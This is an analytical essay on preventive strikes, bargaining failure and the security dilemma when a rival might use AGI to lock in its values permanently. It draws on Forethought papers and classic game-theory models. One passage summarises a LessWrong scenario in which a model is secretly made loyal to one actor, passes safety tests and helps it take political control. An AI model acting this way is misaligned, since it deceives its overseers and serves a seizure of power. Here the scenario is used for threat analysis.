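# Preventive strikes and the security dilemma when a rival could lock in its values permanently

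## What would it mean for one actor to lock in its values permanently?

Rival powers can coexist for generations even if each dislikes the other's values. Suppose two such powers, A and B, would each like the world to be run on their own values. Neither can impose them on the other, but each expects more chances later, because governments fall, alliances shift and children abandon their parents' beliefs. So both are content to coexist. Then A learns that B may soon be able to use advanced artificial intelligence to fix its values permanently for the whole world. B has threatened nobody and may have no such plan, but A still has to decide whether to attack while it can, *entrench first* (fix its own values before B can fix B's), or wait.

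A's predicament belongs partly to the theory of war, which has long dealt with the fear of a rival's future strength, and partly to a newer literature on *value lock-in*. Value lock-in is an event after which powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than before and are very unlikely ever to leave that range. Both bear on whether the prospect of lock-in is enough on its own to make a *balance of power* unstable. A balance of power here is any distribution of power, equal or not, in which no actor can impose its will on all the others.

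A makes a *pre-emptive strike* when it believes that B is about to attack, for example because B's crews are fuelling missiles. A makes a *preventive strike* to stop B from becoming stronger later, when no attack by B is imminent. If A bombs B's data centres three years before B could finish the AI system it wants, the strike is preventive, however well founded A's fear may be. Lock-in mainly supplies a motive for preventive strikes. But that motive can also lead to a pre-emptive strike, since B may guess what A is considering, and A may guess that B has guessed. The economist Thomas Schelling called this pattern the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is an acute form of the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one side takes to be safe make the other side less safe.

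### What counts as lock-in

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most careful definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if powerful actors might have ended up with many different values before then, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. The paper also counts lock-in that ends sooner, if it lasts millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future.

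"Very unlikely" here means roughly the probability that an observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours run their course. A and B don't have that observer's evidence, so either could be quite unsure whether a lock-in has already happened.

The definition allows for lock-in even when change remains possible. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because whether change is possible depends on who would be making it. For example, if engineers build an AI system to dislike a certain reform, it is unclear whether the system has the option of reforming. William MacAskill, another philosopher, adopts their definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) for a similar reason. In what he regards as some of the central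 cases, the people in power could change their views and remake society, but they won't. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and the ordinary ways in which early events shape later ones.

Gaining power also doesn't guarantee that an actor's values will last, since a world dictator might give up power or reconsider how to use it. Values can also outlive the people and governments that first held them. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have caused some of their values to last for an extremely long time, through a constitution that later generations amended and reinterpreted. He cares more about whether values persist than about whether a ruler or regime does. For A, this means that B could win without locking in its values, and A's values would still have some chance if B's citizens could change their minds.

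### Why earlier regimes did not last

Rulers have wanted permanence before, but have generally failed to achieve it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. MacAskill attributes this record partly to a lack of means. Rulers died, could not precisely determine the next generation's values, and could not set up institutions that would reliably represent their goals after their deaths. He also attributes it to disruption by new technology, disease, drought, error, rebellion and foreigners.

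The problems of succession and foreign competition could reinforce each other. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state's survival depends on succession, but that while freer countries exist, it has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He therefore saw danger in any technology that helps solve the succession problem and in any movement towards world government.

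Researchers disagree about how much the deaths of rulers matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, an immortal Stalin would still have faced threats from his generals and from the Americans.

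### What AGI would change

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would deal with these obstacles in three steps. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people.

The first step is to preserve the values without error. Writing preserves values much better than memory does, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. A stored AI mind, or a digital emulation of a human brain, could answer such questions. If an institution keeps many copies and uses the version most of them share, the chance that random local damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. If it also spreads the copies across the Earth, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could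 destroy them all.

The regime also needs agents that will carry out its values faithfully. Human officials and soldiers have aims of their own, so their permanent loyalty is hard to ensure. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect permanent loyalty to be significantly easier to get from AI supporters. That would require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it, because human-level systems would be good enough and a regime without competitors could use slow, wasteful methods to check them. To guard against gradual change, the regime could start fresh copies of the original system for every hard case, brief them differently and have them debate it. MacAskill compares this to having the ghosts of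 Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, interpret the US Constitution.

The last step is to prevent disruption. Here the authors assume a "dominant institution", one that has uncontested military and economic dominance, at least temporarily, and aims to keep it. That assumption matters a great deal for A and B. Such an institution could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and could even assign one to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that, by the authors' estimate, match the computing power of a human brain, and they expect the price to fall. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a comparable institution or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

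They consider the first and third steps solid and the second somewhat less certain. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could do that by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

The paper's claims are about what is feasible. It does not predict that anyone will build such an institution, or say that building one would become possible as soon as AGI exists, and it allows that almost nobody may want an institution whose goals its own founders could never revise. Its claim about millions of years applies only if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself. The argument therefore begins after the rivalry between A and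 B is over, and describes what a winner could do but not how B would win.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) point out that no entity in history has been a dominant institution in the required sense, so the most important question about lock-in is how one could emerge. That is a question about institutions more than technology. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all make that less likely, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI in liberal democracies to a dominant institution. This seems right about lock-in by general consent, but it is less reassuring to A, because B's elections and courts restrain B's government far more at home than abroad.

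MacAskill suggests that if AI speeds up AI research, growth could become so fast that a small lead turns into a decisive one. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. Whether anyone could gain one is disputed. In a companion essay, *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he notes that whoever first seizes the unclaimed energy and materials of the solar system could outgrow everyone else, possibly without fighting.

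A leader also wouldn't need the technology to make its rule permanent from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A could therefore pass the point of no return well before B has the technology to make anything permanent, and there might be no visible sign of it.

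### Two ways to keep outsiders out

Foreign interference is the source of change most relevant to A, because A would be the one interfering. MacAskill sees two ways it could end. One is hegemony, in which a single power or bloc dominates everyone else. The other is lasting *defence-dominance*, in which holding territory is so much easier than taking it that even weak actors keep what they have, and a balance of power lasts forever. A possible small example from history is the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom Assadi mentions in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farmers could not reach the islands before ocean navigation improved, which may be why the islanders kept a way of life that farmers had displaced on the continents.

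Hegemony by B and lasting defence-dominance can both satisfy the definition of global value lock-in, but only hegemony clearly threatens rivals. If B becomes hegemon, A's values survive only if B tolerates them. Under lasting defence-dominance, A and B can each entrench their own values at home, and neither has much to gain by attacking. However, everyone then keeps permanently whatever they held when defence-dominance began. MacAskill's example is the settlement of other star systems on a finders-keepers basis, where the groups that are strongest at the start would keep essentially all resources indefinitely. A could therefore accept lasting defence-dominance but still fear the competition for resources just before it begins.

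Even if nobody locks anything in, competition might erode A's values over the centuries, whether or not B contributes. Assadi argues that without a world government, strong coordination among many actors or a strong advantage for defence, competition will push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread through this kind of competition, though early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers they displaced.

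### Who A and B could be

A and B need not be states, since MacAskill's hegemon could also be a company, an alliance or a world government. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher at Formation Research, which works on lock-in, adds factions inside a state. In one of its scenarios, an actor tampers with the training of a widely used AI system to make it secretly loyal to that actor. The system passes its safety tests, spreads through critical infrastructure and then helps the actor take political control. Other pathways in the post involve a handful of AI companies, AI systems that nobody controls, or a war between great powers that leaves one state in charge.

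The kind of actor affects what a strike could accomplish. An army can bomb another country's data centres, but a state that fears a foreign company has to deal with the government that hosts it. If the actor is a conspiracy, there may be no target to strike. State A might also trust state B's present government but fear whoever will control B's AI systems in five years.

### Doubts about permanence

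*AGI and Lock-in* itself treats value drift as a serious risk. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, something it learns may eventually change them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge and values cannot be separated in real intelligence. If so, there is no guarantee that a system that keeps learning will keep its values. The proposed remedies are frequent resets, supervision by less-informed copies and, in the extreme, a ban on any philosophy or technology that might cause trouble. The ban would probably work, but only for a ruler without rivals. As in Caplan's dilemma, a regime that stops learning while others continue will fall behind, so dominance is required for permanent lock-in as well as helping to achieve it.

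In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) doubts both that one actor could take over and that its values would stay fixed. He observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but still change their values, and that a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. The only scenario he finds remotely adequate for lock-in is a single AI system suddenly outstripping everyone, which he thinks is improbable. Even then, he expects competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

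Hanson's point about immortality is sound, but it does little to weaken the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, which relies on resets and cross-checks that no firm or city has ever had. His doubt about the takeover is a more serious objection, because the argument assumes dominance from the start. In *Will World Government Rot?* he also suggests that global governance might make the whole world system decay. He later conceded in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had overlooked the most worrying scenario, a competent world government with bad values.

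These doubts about permanence may not reassure A much. Even if B's regime collapsed after a thousand years, everyone now alive in A would have spent the rest of their lives under it. A's leaders also have to act before anyone can know whether the sceptics are right. If they think B's lead will probably become irreversible, they have the same motive to strike or to entrench their own values first as they would if they were certain. They will also suspect B's assurance that permanence is impossible, even if it is sincere, because a power about to achieve permanence would say the same thing.

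## How can two actors who both prefer peace end up striking?

Suppose A and B would each gain less from a successful surprise attack than from continued peace. Each side's only reason to attack is then the fear that the other will. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this fear can grow until both attack, even if both reason correctly.

The best-known version of the argument, in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), opens with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot. He may also think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each might then fire in self-defence, even though the other would fire only in self-defence.

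Two sides can face this problem without being enemies. Schelling pointed out that business partners are in the same position if each is slightly tempted to run off with the joint funds and suspects the other of planning to. The same is true of a gang under pressure from the police, whose members may kill anyone who might inform, which gives those people a reason to inform.

Schelling first tried to model how each round of "he thinks I think" might add a little more reason to shoot. He used an endless list of probabilities: the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder wants to, the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because nothing in the situation determines the later probabilities. Each has to be guessed separately, and people soon tire of guessing.

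### A known risk is either harmless or fatal

In his next model, each side has some chance of attacking even when it shouldn't, perhaps because its leader is irrational, has misjudged the stakes or makes a mistake. Each side knows both probabilities. The table gives A's payoffs in a simple game of this kind, and B's are the mirror image.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10 | −10 |
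| **A strikes** | 8 | 0 |

Let q be the chance that B strikes. On average, waiting gives A 10(1 − q) − 10q, or 10 − 20q. Striking gives it 8(1 − q), or 8 − 8q. Waiting is therefore best as long as q is at most 1/6.

Now suppose that each side has a 5% chance of striking regardless. If B otherwise waits, A can expect 9 from waiting and 7.6 from striking, so it waits, and B does the same by the same reasoning. Fear of the other's fear adds no further risk of attack here, because each side can see that 5% is too little to make the other strike. Similarly, with Schelling's own numbers, a 20% chance on each side left the peace intact and an 80% chance made both sides attack, with no gradual increase in between. The result was the same when he let the two sides take turns, however many they had.

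Suppose instead that a successful strike would let B lock in its values permanently, changing A's loss from −10 to −100. Waiting now gives A 10 − 110q, and the limit on q falls from 1/6 to 1/51, or about 2%. The same 5% chance now exceeds the limit. A can expect 4.5 from waiting and 7.6 from striking, so it strikes. B expects this and strikes too, and both get 0, although each could have expected 4.5 if both had waited. The fear of a permanent loss has turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does.

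*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) gives the general rule. The payoff from peace is 1, and the payoff when both sides strike is 0. The payoff from striking alone is g, and the loss from waiting while the other side strikes is l. Peace is possible only if the chance that each side is determined to attack is at most 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)). The game above has g = 0.8, with l = 1 in the first version and l = 10 in the second. As l grows, the limit shrinks towards zero, so any risk above zero makes peace impossible if the loss is large enough.

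The rule also shows that trust has to be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that A is peaceful, but there is a 5% chance that B is not. In the second version of the game, A strikes because it fears B, and B strikes because it can see that A will, even though B knows A is peaceful.

The −100 affects A's choice only because A can avoid it by striking. If A also got −100 when both sides struck, waiting would be best at any q below 1. So the fear that B will win permanently doesn't give A's leaders a reason to strike first unless they also believe that an attack would prevent the lock-in.

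Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called the limit on q the "critical risk". Then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, he wanted military planners to pay more attention to how their choices affected the Soviet Union's critical risk. One proposal at the time was to put unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would add little to American retaliation. But they would do a lot of damage in an American first strike, which would make it more dangerous for the Soviet Union to wait. A smaller fear of attack would be enough to make it strike. America's own critical risk would also fall, because it would have more to gain by using the missiles first.

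### How false alarms make fear grow

Schelling found situations in which each side's fear increases the other's. In the simplest, people shoot from nervousness rather than calculation. If a burglar looks nervous, the householder becomes more nervous and more likely to shoot, and the burglar notices and becomes more nervous too. A government that decides by vote can behave in much the same way, even if every voter is rational. Some members will vote to attack at a lower level of danger than others, so the chance of a majority for attack rises gradually with the threat.

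A single rational leader can get into the same spiral by relying on an imperfect warning system. The system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. If A thinks an attack has become more likely, it will usually demand less evidence before retaliating, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. B then has reason to demand less evidence too. Depending on the numbers, the danger either settles at a higher level or keeps rising. Even if it settles, both sides would be safer if both demanded more evidence. In one symmetrical version of the model, they would even prefer to have no warning systems at all.

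It would be hard to build a warning system for a lock-in bid, because the point of no return might pass without any visible sign. A's intelligence service would have to decide how much evidence of a secret training run to treat as proof of a bid for world control. If the service waits for certainty, its warning may come too late, but a lower standard means more false alarms.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's work suggests that clear observation makes peace easier to sustain. In one of their games, A moves first, and B sees A's move before choosing its own. A then has less reason to strike, because it can't catch B unprepared. If B always reads A's move correctly, the limit on A's distrust in the −100 game rises from about 2% to about 9%, so peace is possible even with a 5% chance that B is bent on attack. But if B mistakes one peaceful move in twenty for an attack, the limit falls to about 4%, and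 a 5% chance again prevents peace. The game also assumes that B has time to respond after seeing an attack. That may be true of an army massing on a border, but it is much less likely to be true of an AI system with secret loyalties.

### Preparations that look like threats

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who stay at their posts catch a stag together and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a poorer meal and the others get nothing. They all most want everyone to stay, so a hunter has no reason to leave unless he doubts the others. Two actors, A and B, face payoffs that depend partly on what each has built. They are in a stag hunt as long as each knows that the other prefers peace.

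Unlike the hunters, states also face the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this only half right, because Grey overlooked how much Germany could lose at sea.

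Officials can also forget that peace is an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not what would happen if neither did.

In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other side doesn't. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. Americans debating whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb disagreed mainly about whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents thought it had enough of a margin to do so, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The current argument about whether a lead in AI could become decisive is much the same.

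Jervis then distinguished four possible worlds, based on whether attackers have the advantage over defenders and whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

| | Outsiders can't tell them apart | Outsiders can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states prepare to attack and look like aggressors | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; preparations give some warning |
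| **Defence has the advantage** | A security dilemma, but states can become safe without threatening others much | Doubly stable: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

A short online post, *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis’ Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, places AI in Jervis's "doubly dangerous" world. It treats AI capabilities as offence and AI safety as defence, and suggests that outsiders can't reliably tell which one an organisation is investing in. The post calls this analogy weak. The analogy is even weaker for lock-in, because the alignment research that helps B avoid accidents would also help it keep its AI systems loyal.

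Most preparations for lock-in seem hard for outsiders to interpret. B would want large data centres, loyal AI systems and close monitoring of dangerous weapons whether it meant to rule the world or just to protect itself. Even if B openly fixed its values at home, A couldn't tell whether B would stop there.

It is less clear whether offence would have the advantage. If a small lead in AI can become decisive, A and B are in the doubly dangerous world. If a weaker power could still defend itself against a superintelligent rival, they are in the milder world below it, and A could watch B's preparations more calmly. Nobody knows which world they are in, so A's leaders may act as if it were the dangerous one even if it isn't.

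However, a greater offensive advantage may not always be bad for peace. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a model of two states and historical examples to argue that it can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

### How small private doubts unravel peace

Schelling's model assumes that each side knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason. In practice, governments know their own intentions better than their rivals'. Baliga and Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that with such private information, each side's fear can increase the other's, even when both are rational.

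In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If only one builds, it gains a small amount, µ, and the other suffers a large loss, d. Building also has a cost, c, which includes political and moral reluctance as well as money. Each government knows only its own c. Nearly all governments have a c above µ, so they would prefer that neither side build. The rare government with a c below µ builds regardless of what the other does.

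Suppose that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, that µ is 0.1 and that d is 20. Then only 1% of governments would build regardless of what others do. But the least reluctant of the rest now face a 1% chance of losing 20, so they build too, which raises the share to about 3%. Knowing this, slightly more reluctant governments also build, and the share rises to 7%, 15%, 31%, 62% and finally 100%, although 99% of governments would have preferred that nobody built.

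Fear was all-or-nothing in Schelling's model because each side had a single known threshold. Here, governments have different costs, so each group that decides to build gives the next group enough reason to build too. Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if F(c) × d is at least c at every possible cost, everyone builds, however rare the truly aggressive governments are. If too few governments have low costs, this process can stop early, and some may not build. The prospect of a permanent loss raises d, which makes the condition easier to meet and so makes it more likely that everyone builds.

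Baliga and Sjöström think the model can also apply to decisions to start a war, with "attack" in place of "build", unless striking first brings a large advantage. If the advantage is large, governments may want to attack even when they expect the other side to hold back, and mutual fear is no longer the main problem.

### When greater capability deters and when it provokes

More powerful weapons make war worse, but whether that makes war less likely depends on which of two motives the weapons affect more, according to Chassang and Padro i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010). The predatory motive is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. The pre-emptive motive is how much better off it would be striking than waiting if its rival attacked.

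In the first version of the game above, A does 2 points worse by attacking a peaceful rival, getting 8 instead of 10. If the rival is striking, A does 10 points better by striking too, getting 0 instead of −10. If both sides know all the payoffs, peace is possible as long as the predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, isn't positive. Here it is −2, so peace is possible.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let each side form its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth, and allow for rare cases in which peace is worth so little that a side would attack even a peaceful rival. In a symmetrical game, peace now survives only if the loss from attacking a peaceful rival is greater than the saving from pre-emption. This is true even if the estimates are almost perfect. Here the loss is 2 and the saving is 10, so peace fails. With a permanent loss of −100, the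 saving rises to 100.

To see why, suppose A's estimate leaves it just undecided between waiting and attacking. B's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than A's, so A has to allow for roughly a 50% chance that B will attack. Peace is therefore safe only if waiting is still best when the other side is as likely to attack as not, which is much harder to satisfy than the one-in-six test. This may be too strict for governments with a long record of peace, since they have other evidence about what to expect from each other. Still, the 5% risk in the first game is harmless only if both sides know the payoffs.

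When both sides acquire more weapons, each usually gains less by attacking a peaceful rival. But waiting may also become more dangerous compared with striking first, and if that effect is larger, the weapons make war more likely. Very large nuclear arsenals deter attacks because both countries would be ruined whoever fired first. Automatic rifles in a civil war may encourage attacks, since they can devastate whichever side is caught unprepared.

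The ability to lock in values looks more like the rifles, at least if the first side to use it wins and the other loses permanently. It could be even worse, because the prospect of permanent control could raise the payoff from striking first, which Chassang and Padro i Miquel assume falls as both sides arm.

They also found that unequal strength can help keep the peace. If A is far stronger than B, A has little to fear from a surprise attack and B gains little by making one, so neither has much reason to pre-empt. This suggests that helping the weaker side catch up could sometimes be dangerous. But it doesn't justify giving one side all the power, because peace still requires B to keep enough weapons to make conquest unattractive to A.

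Outside intervention has a similar double effect. If a third party would stop any war after a while, attackers have less to fear from a long conflict, but so do victims. Intervention is most useful when the victim's position would otherwise keep getting worse. Lock-in would be an extreme case of this, but after a permanent victory there might be no third party strong enough to intervene.

### What talk can and cannot repair

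Talking is most useful when both sides want peace and the known risks are low. Schelling thought that in this case even an informal agreement would be enough, because once each side expected the other to wait, neither would want to cheat.

Peace is harder to keep when neither government knows the other's aims. Every government, including an aggressive one, wants its rival to hold back, so all of them have reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that when fear would otherwise lead governments to arm, they all still build weapons even if the tougher ones say "hawk" and the gentler ones say "dove".

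Another arrangement does work. Moderately tough governments say "hawk", while both the gentlest and the most aggressive say "dove". If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the gentle governments hold back and the aggressive ones build.

Moderately tough governments are willing to say "hawk" because they care most about matching the other side, and doing so lets them know for certain what the other side will do. Once they no longer say "dove", the chain of fear breaks, because a gentle government has to worry only about very aggressive rivals and not about those slightly tougher than itself. If very aggressive rivals are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

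The arrangement can't expose the most aggressive governments, because they say the same thing as the least aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one and which Hitler had no intention of keeping. A government that trusts the wrong rival in an ordinary arms race may have time to recover, but it may not have that time if the rival is about to lock in its values.

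Repeated contact can also build trust, but only under some conditions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky studied a version of their game in which the sides meet repeatedly. If each side knows how the other has interpreted its actions, two peaceful sides eventually recognise each other and settle into peace. If misreadings stay private, the sides can get stuck in conflict or keep falling back into it. This is a good reason for A and B to tell each other quickly when a move has alarmed them. But building trust this way takes repeated interactions, and a successful bid for lock-in could leave no further chance to do so.

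Talk alone doesn't fix a faulty warning system either. A and B could agree to demand more evidence before attacking, but neither could see what standard the other would apply in a crisis. If one broke the agreement, the other might find out only when the war began.

Schelling therefore looked for measures that both sides could see. One side might pay to improve the other's warning system, or visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. B might likewise gain from giving A a reliable view of its most powerful AI systems, even if A offered nothing in return.

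Jervis also pointed out that leaders who sincerely support the present balance can't bind themselves or their successors to go on supporting it. Even if B convinced A that it has no wish to attack today, A would still have to wonder what B will want once it is stronger.

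## Why would an actor fight now rather than be overtaken later?

Suppose A and B have overcome the fears that Schelling described. Each knows the other's aims, neither raises false alarms, and A is certain that B will never attack it. A may still have a reason to start a war, because B is growing stronger and will soon be able to dictate terms without attacking anyone.

That reason doesn't explain a preventive war by itself, because war would hurt both sides and B, which wants to survive until it is strong, has good reason to offer A concessions to avoid one. An explanation also has to show why B can't concede enough to satisfy A.

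### Why some deal should beat war

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated the puzzle with two people dividing $100. They keep the money if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

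The same is true at other odds. Let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c and k be the losses that fighting itself would impose on A and B, as fractions of the value of what is in dispute. If neither side likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − c and p + k to war. Because both losses are above zero, such shares always exist. A strong side can demand more than a weak one, but strength alone doesn't make fighting better than every deal.

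Fearon thought that most explanations of war don't show why two governments would pass up a settlement they would both prefer to war. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force doesn't explain this, nor does the fact that a state can sometimes gain more from war than from the status quo.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. If both people in the $100 example are sure of victory, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, and telling the truth can weaken their own position. In 1904 Japan knew far more than Russia about how a war between them would go, but explaining its plans would have helped Russia counter them.

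AI could make such disagreements common. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellites can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms it runs there or what its unreleased systems can do. Spies and inspectors could reduce that problem, but they could do little about the other obstacle to a deal, which remains even when both sides know everything.

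### Why B can't promise enough

A *commitment problem* is the failure of a bargain that both sides would prefer, because one side cannot bind itself to keep the bargain once it is stronger. In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states, A and B, divide something valuable in every period, and B will be stronger from the next period on. B can be generous today, but once it is stronger it will demand everything its new strength allows, and A will give in because fighting would by then be even worse. A can foresee this. If A's decline is large enough compared with the damage from war, nothing B can hand over today will make up for what A will lose.

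In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival overtakes it. This differs from the usual picture of preventive war, in which the declining state strikes because it expects its rival to attack later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained lasting leverage over the United States, which depended on the oil Iraq would have controlled.

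The two sides needn't misunderstand each other either. In the model, they agree about the odds, know each other's motives, and both want to avoid the losses of war. B need not be unusually greedy, since even a moderate government will ask for more once it is stronger. A can't trust B's promise because B will later be strong enough to demand more, and learning more about B's character doesn't change that.

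Learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly in the hope that he wanted little. By the eve of war they were increasingly confident that they faced someone they would rather fight than satisfy. If uncertainty had been the only problem, learning more should have helped them find a settlement both sides would accept.

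A also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, B would gain nothing by pressing its advantage, and A would have no reason to fight today. But B knows that when next period came, A would do better by accepting the worse terms than by fighting, so A's threat to fight would not be credible.

### What the numbers look like

Suppose A and B share something worth 1 in every period, forever. Both value each period at 95% of the one before it (a discount factor of 0.95), so the whole future, including the present period, is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but the war destroys 20% of it. A has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 8 to A.

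A later chapter by Powell, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, shows how much B can offer A for peace when B makes all the offers. B can give A all of the present period, which is worth 1. After that, A can count on only what it could still get by fighting, because B will offer no more than it has to.

If A's chance of winning stays at 0.5, a war next period will again be worth 8 to A, or 7.6 today. Peace can therefore be worth up to 8.6 to A, which is more than the 8 it would get by fighting now, so B can offer enough to prevent a war. B will offer less than everything available in the first period, since A needs only 8 in total to accept peace.

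If A's later chance of winning falls to 0.4, a war next period will be worth 6.4 to A, or 6.08 today, so the best peace B can offer is worth 7.08. That is less than A expects from war now, so A fights, even though its chance of winning would fall by only ten percentage points and both sides know that war will destroy a fifth of everything. With these numbers, A fights whenever it expects a later chance of winning below about 46%.

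If B can fix its values permanently next period and leave A nothing, A's chance of winning a later war falls to 0. A then has no threat left to make, so peace is worth at most 1 to A, which is all B can hand over today. War is still worth 8, and its value to A would fall to 1 only if it destroyed 90% of everything, so A prefers any war that destroys less. If A and B care more about the future and have a discount factor of 0.99, the whole future is worth 100, and A prefers any war that destroys less than 98%.

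Patience usually helps rivals cooperate, because each has more to lose if the other stops cooperating. Here it makes A more willing to fight, because a more patient A puts more weight on all the periods in which B would rule. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) argue in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* that patience has this effect whenever fighting today decides who holds the advantage later.

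A doesn't need good odds either. With the original discount factor and a war that destroys 20%, fighting is worth more than 1 if A's chance of winning is above 6.25%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the chance only has to be above 1.25%. So if A's leaders believed in the lock-in and saw no other way to prevent it, they might start a war they would almost certainly lose.

### Powell's general condition

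These results assume that B takes every advantage later. Custom, or the way the two sides negotiate, might lead B to settle for less. But Powell found a condition under which a peaceful and efficient outcome is impossible no matter how they negotiate.

Let V be the value of the whole future, including the present period, and let δ be the discount factor. Let F be what A could secure by fighting now, G what B could secure by fighting now, and G′ what B could secure by fighting next period. However generous B feels, it cannot credibly promise to end up with less than G′ from next period on, because it could always fight and get that much. The most it can promise A is then the whole of the present period and everything after it beyond G′, or 1 + δ(V − G′). If F is larger than this, A fights. Rearranging gives

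δG′ − G > V − (F + G).

The left side is how much B's fighting position improves from one period to the next. The right side is what the two actors save by not fighting, since V is the total they have to divide and F + G is what they would have between them after a war. War follows when the shift in power within a single period is larger than that saving.

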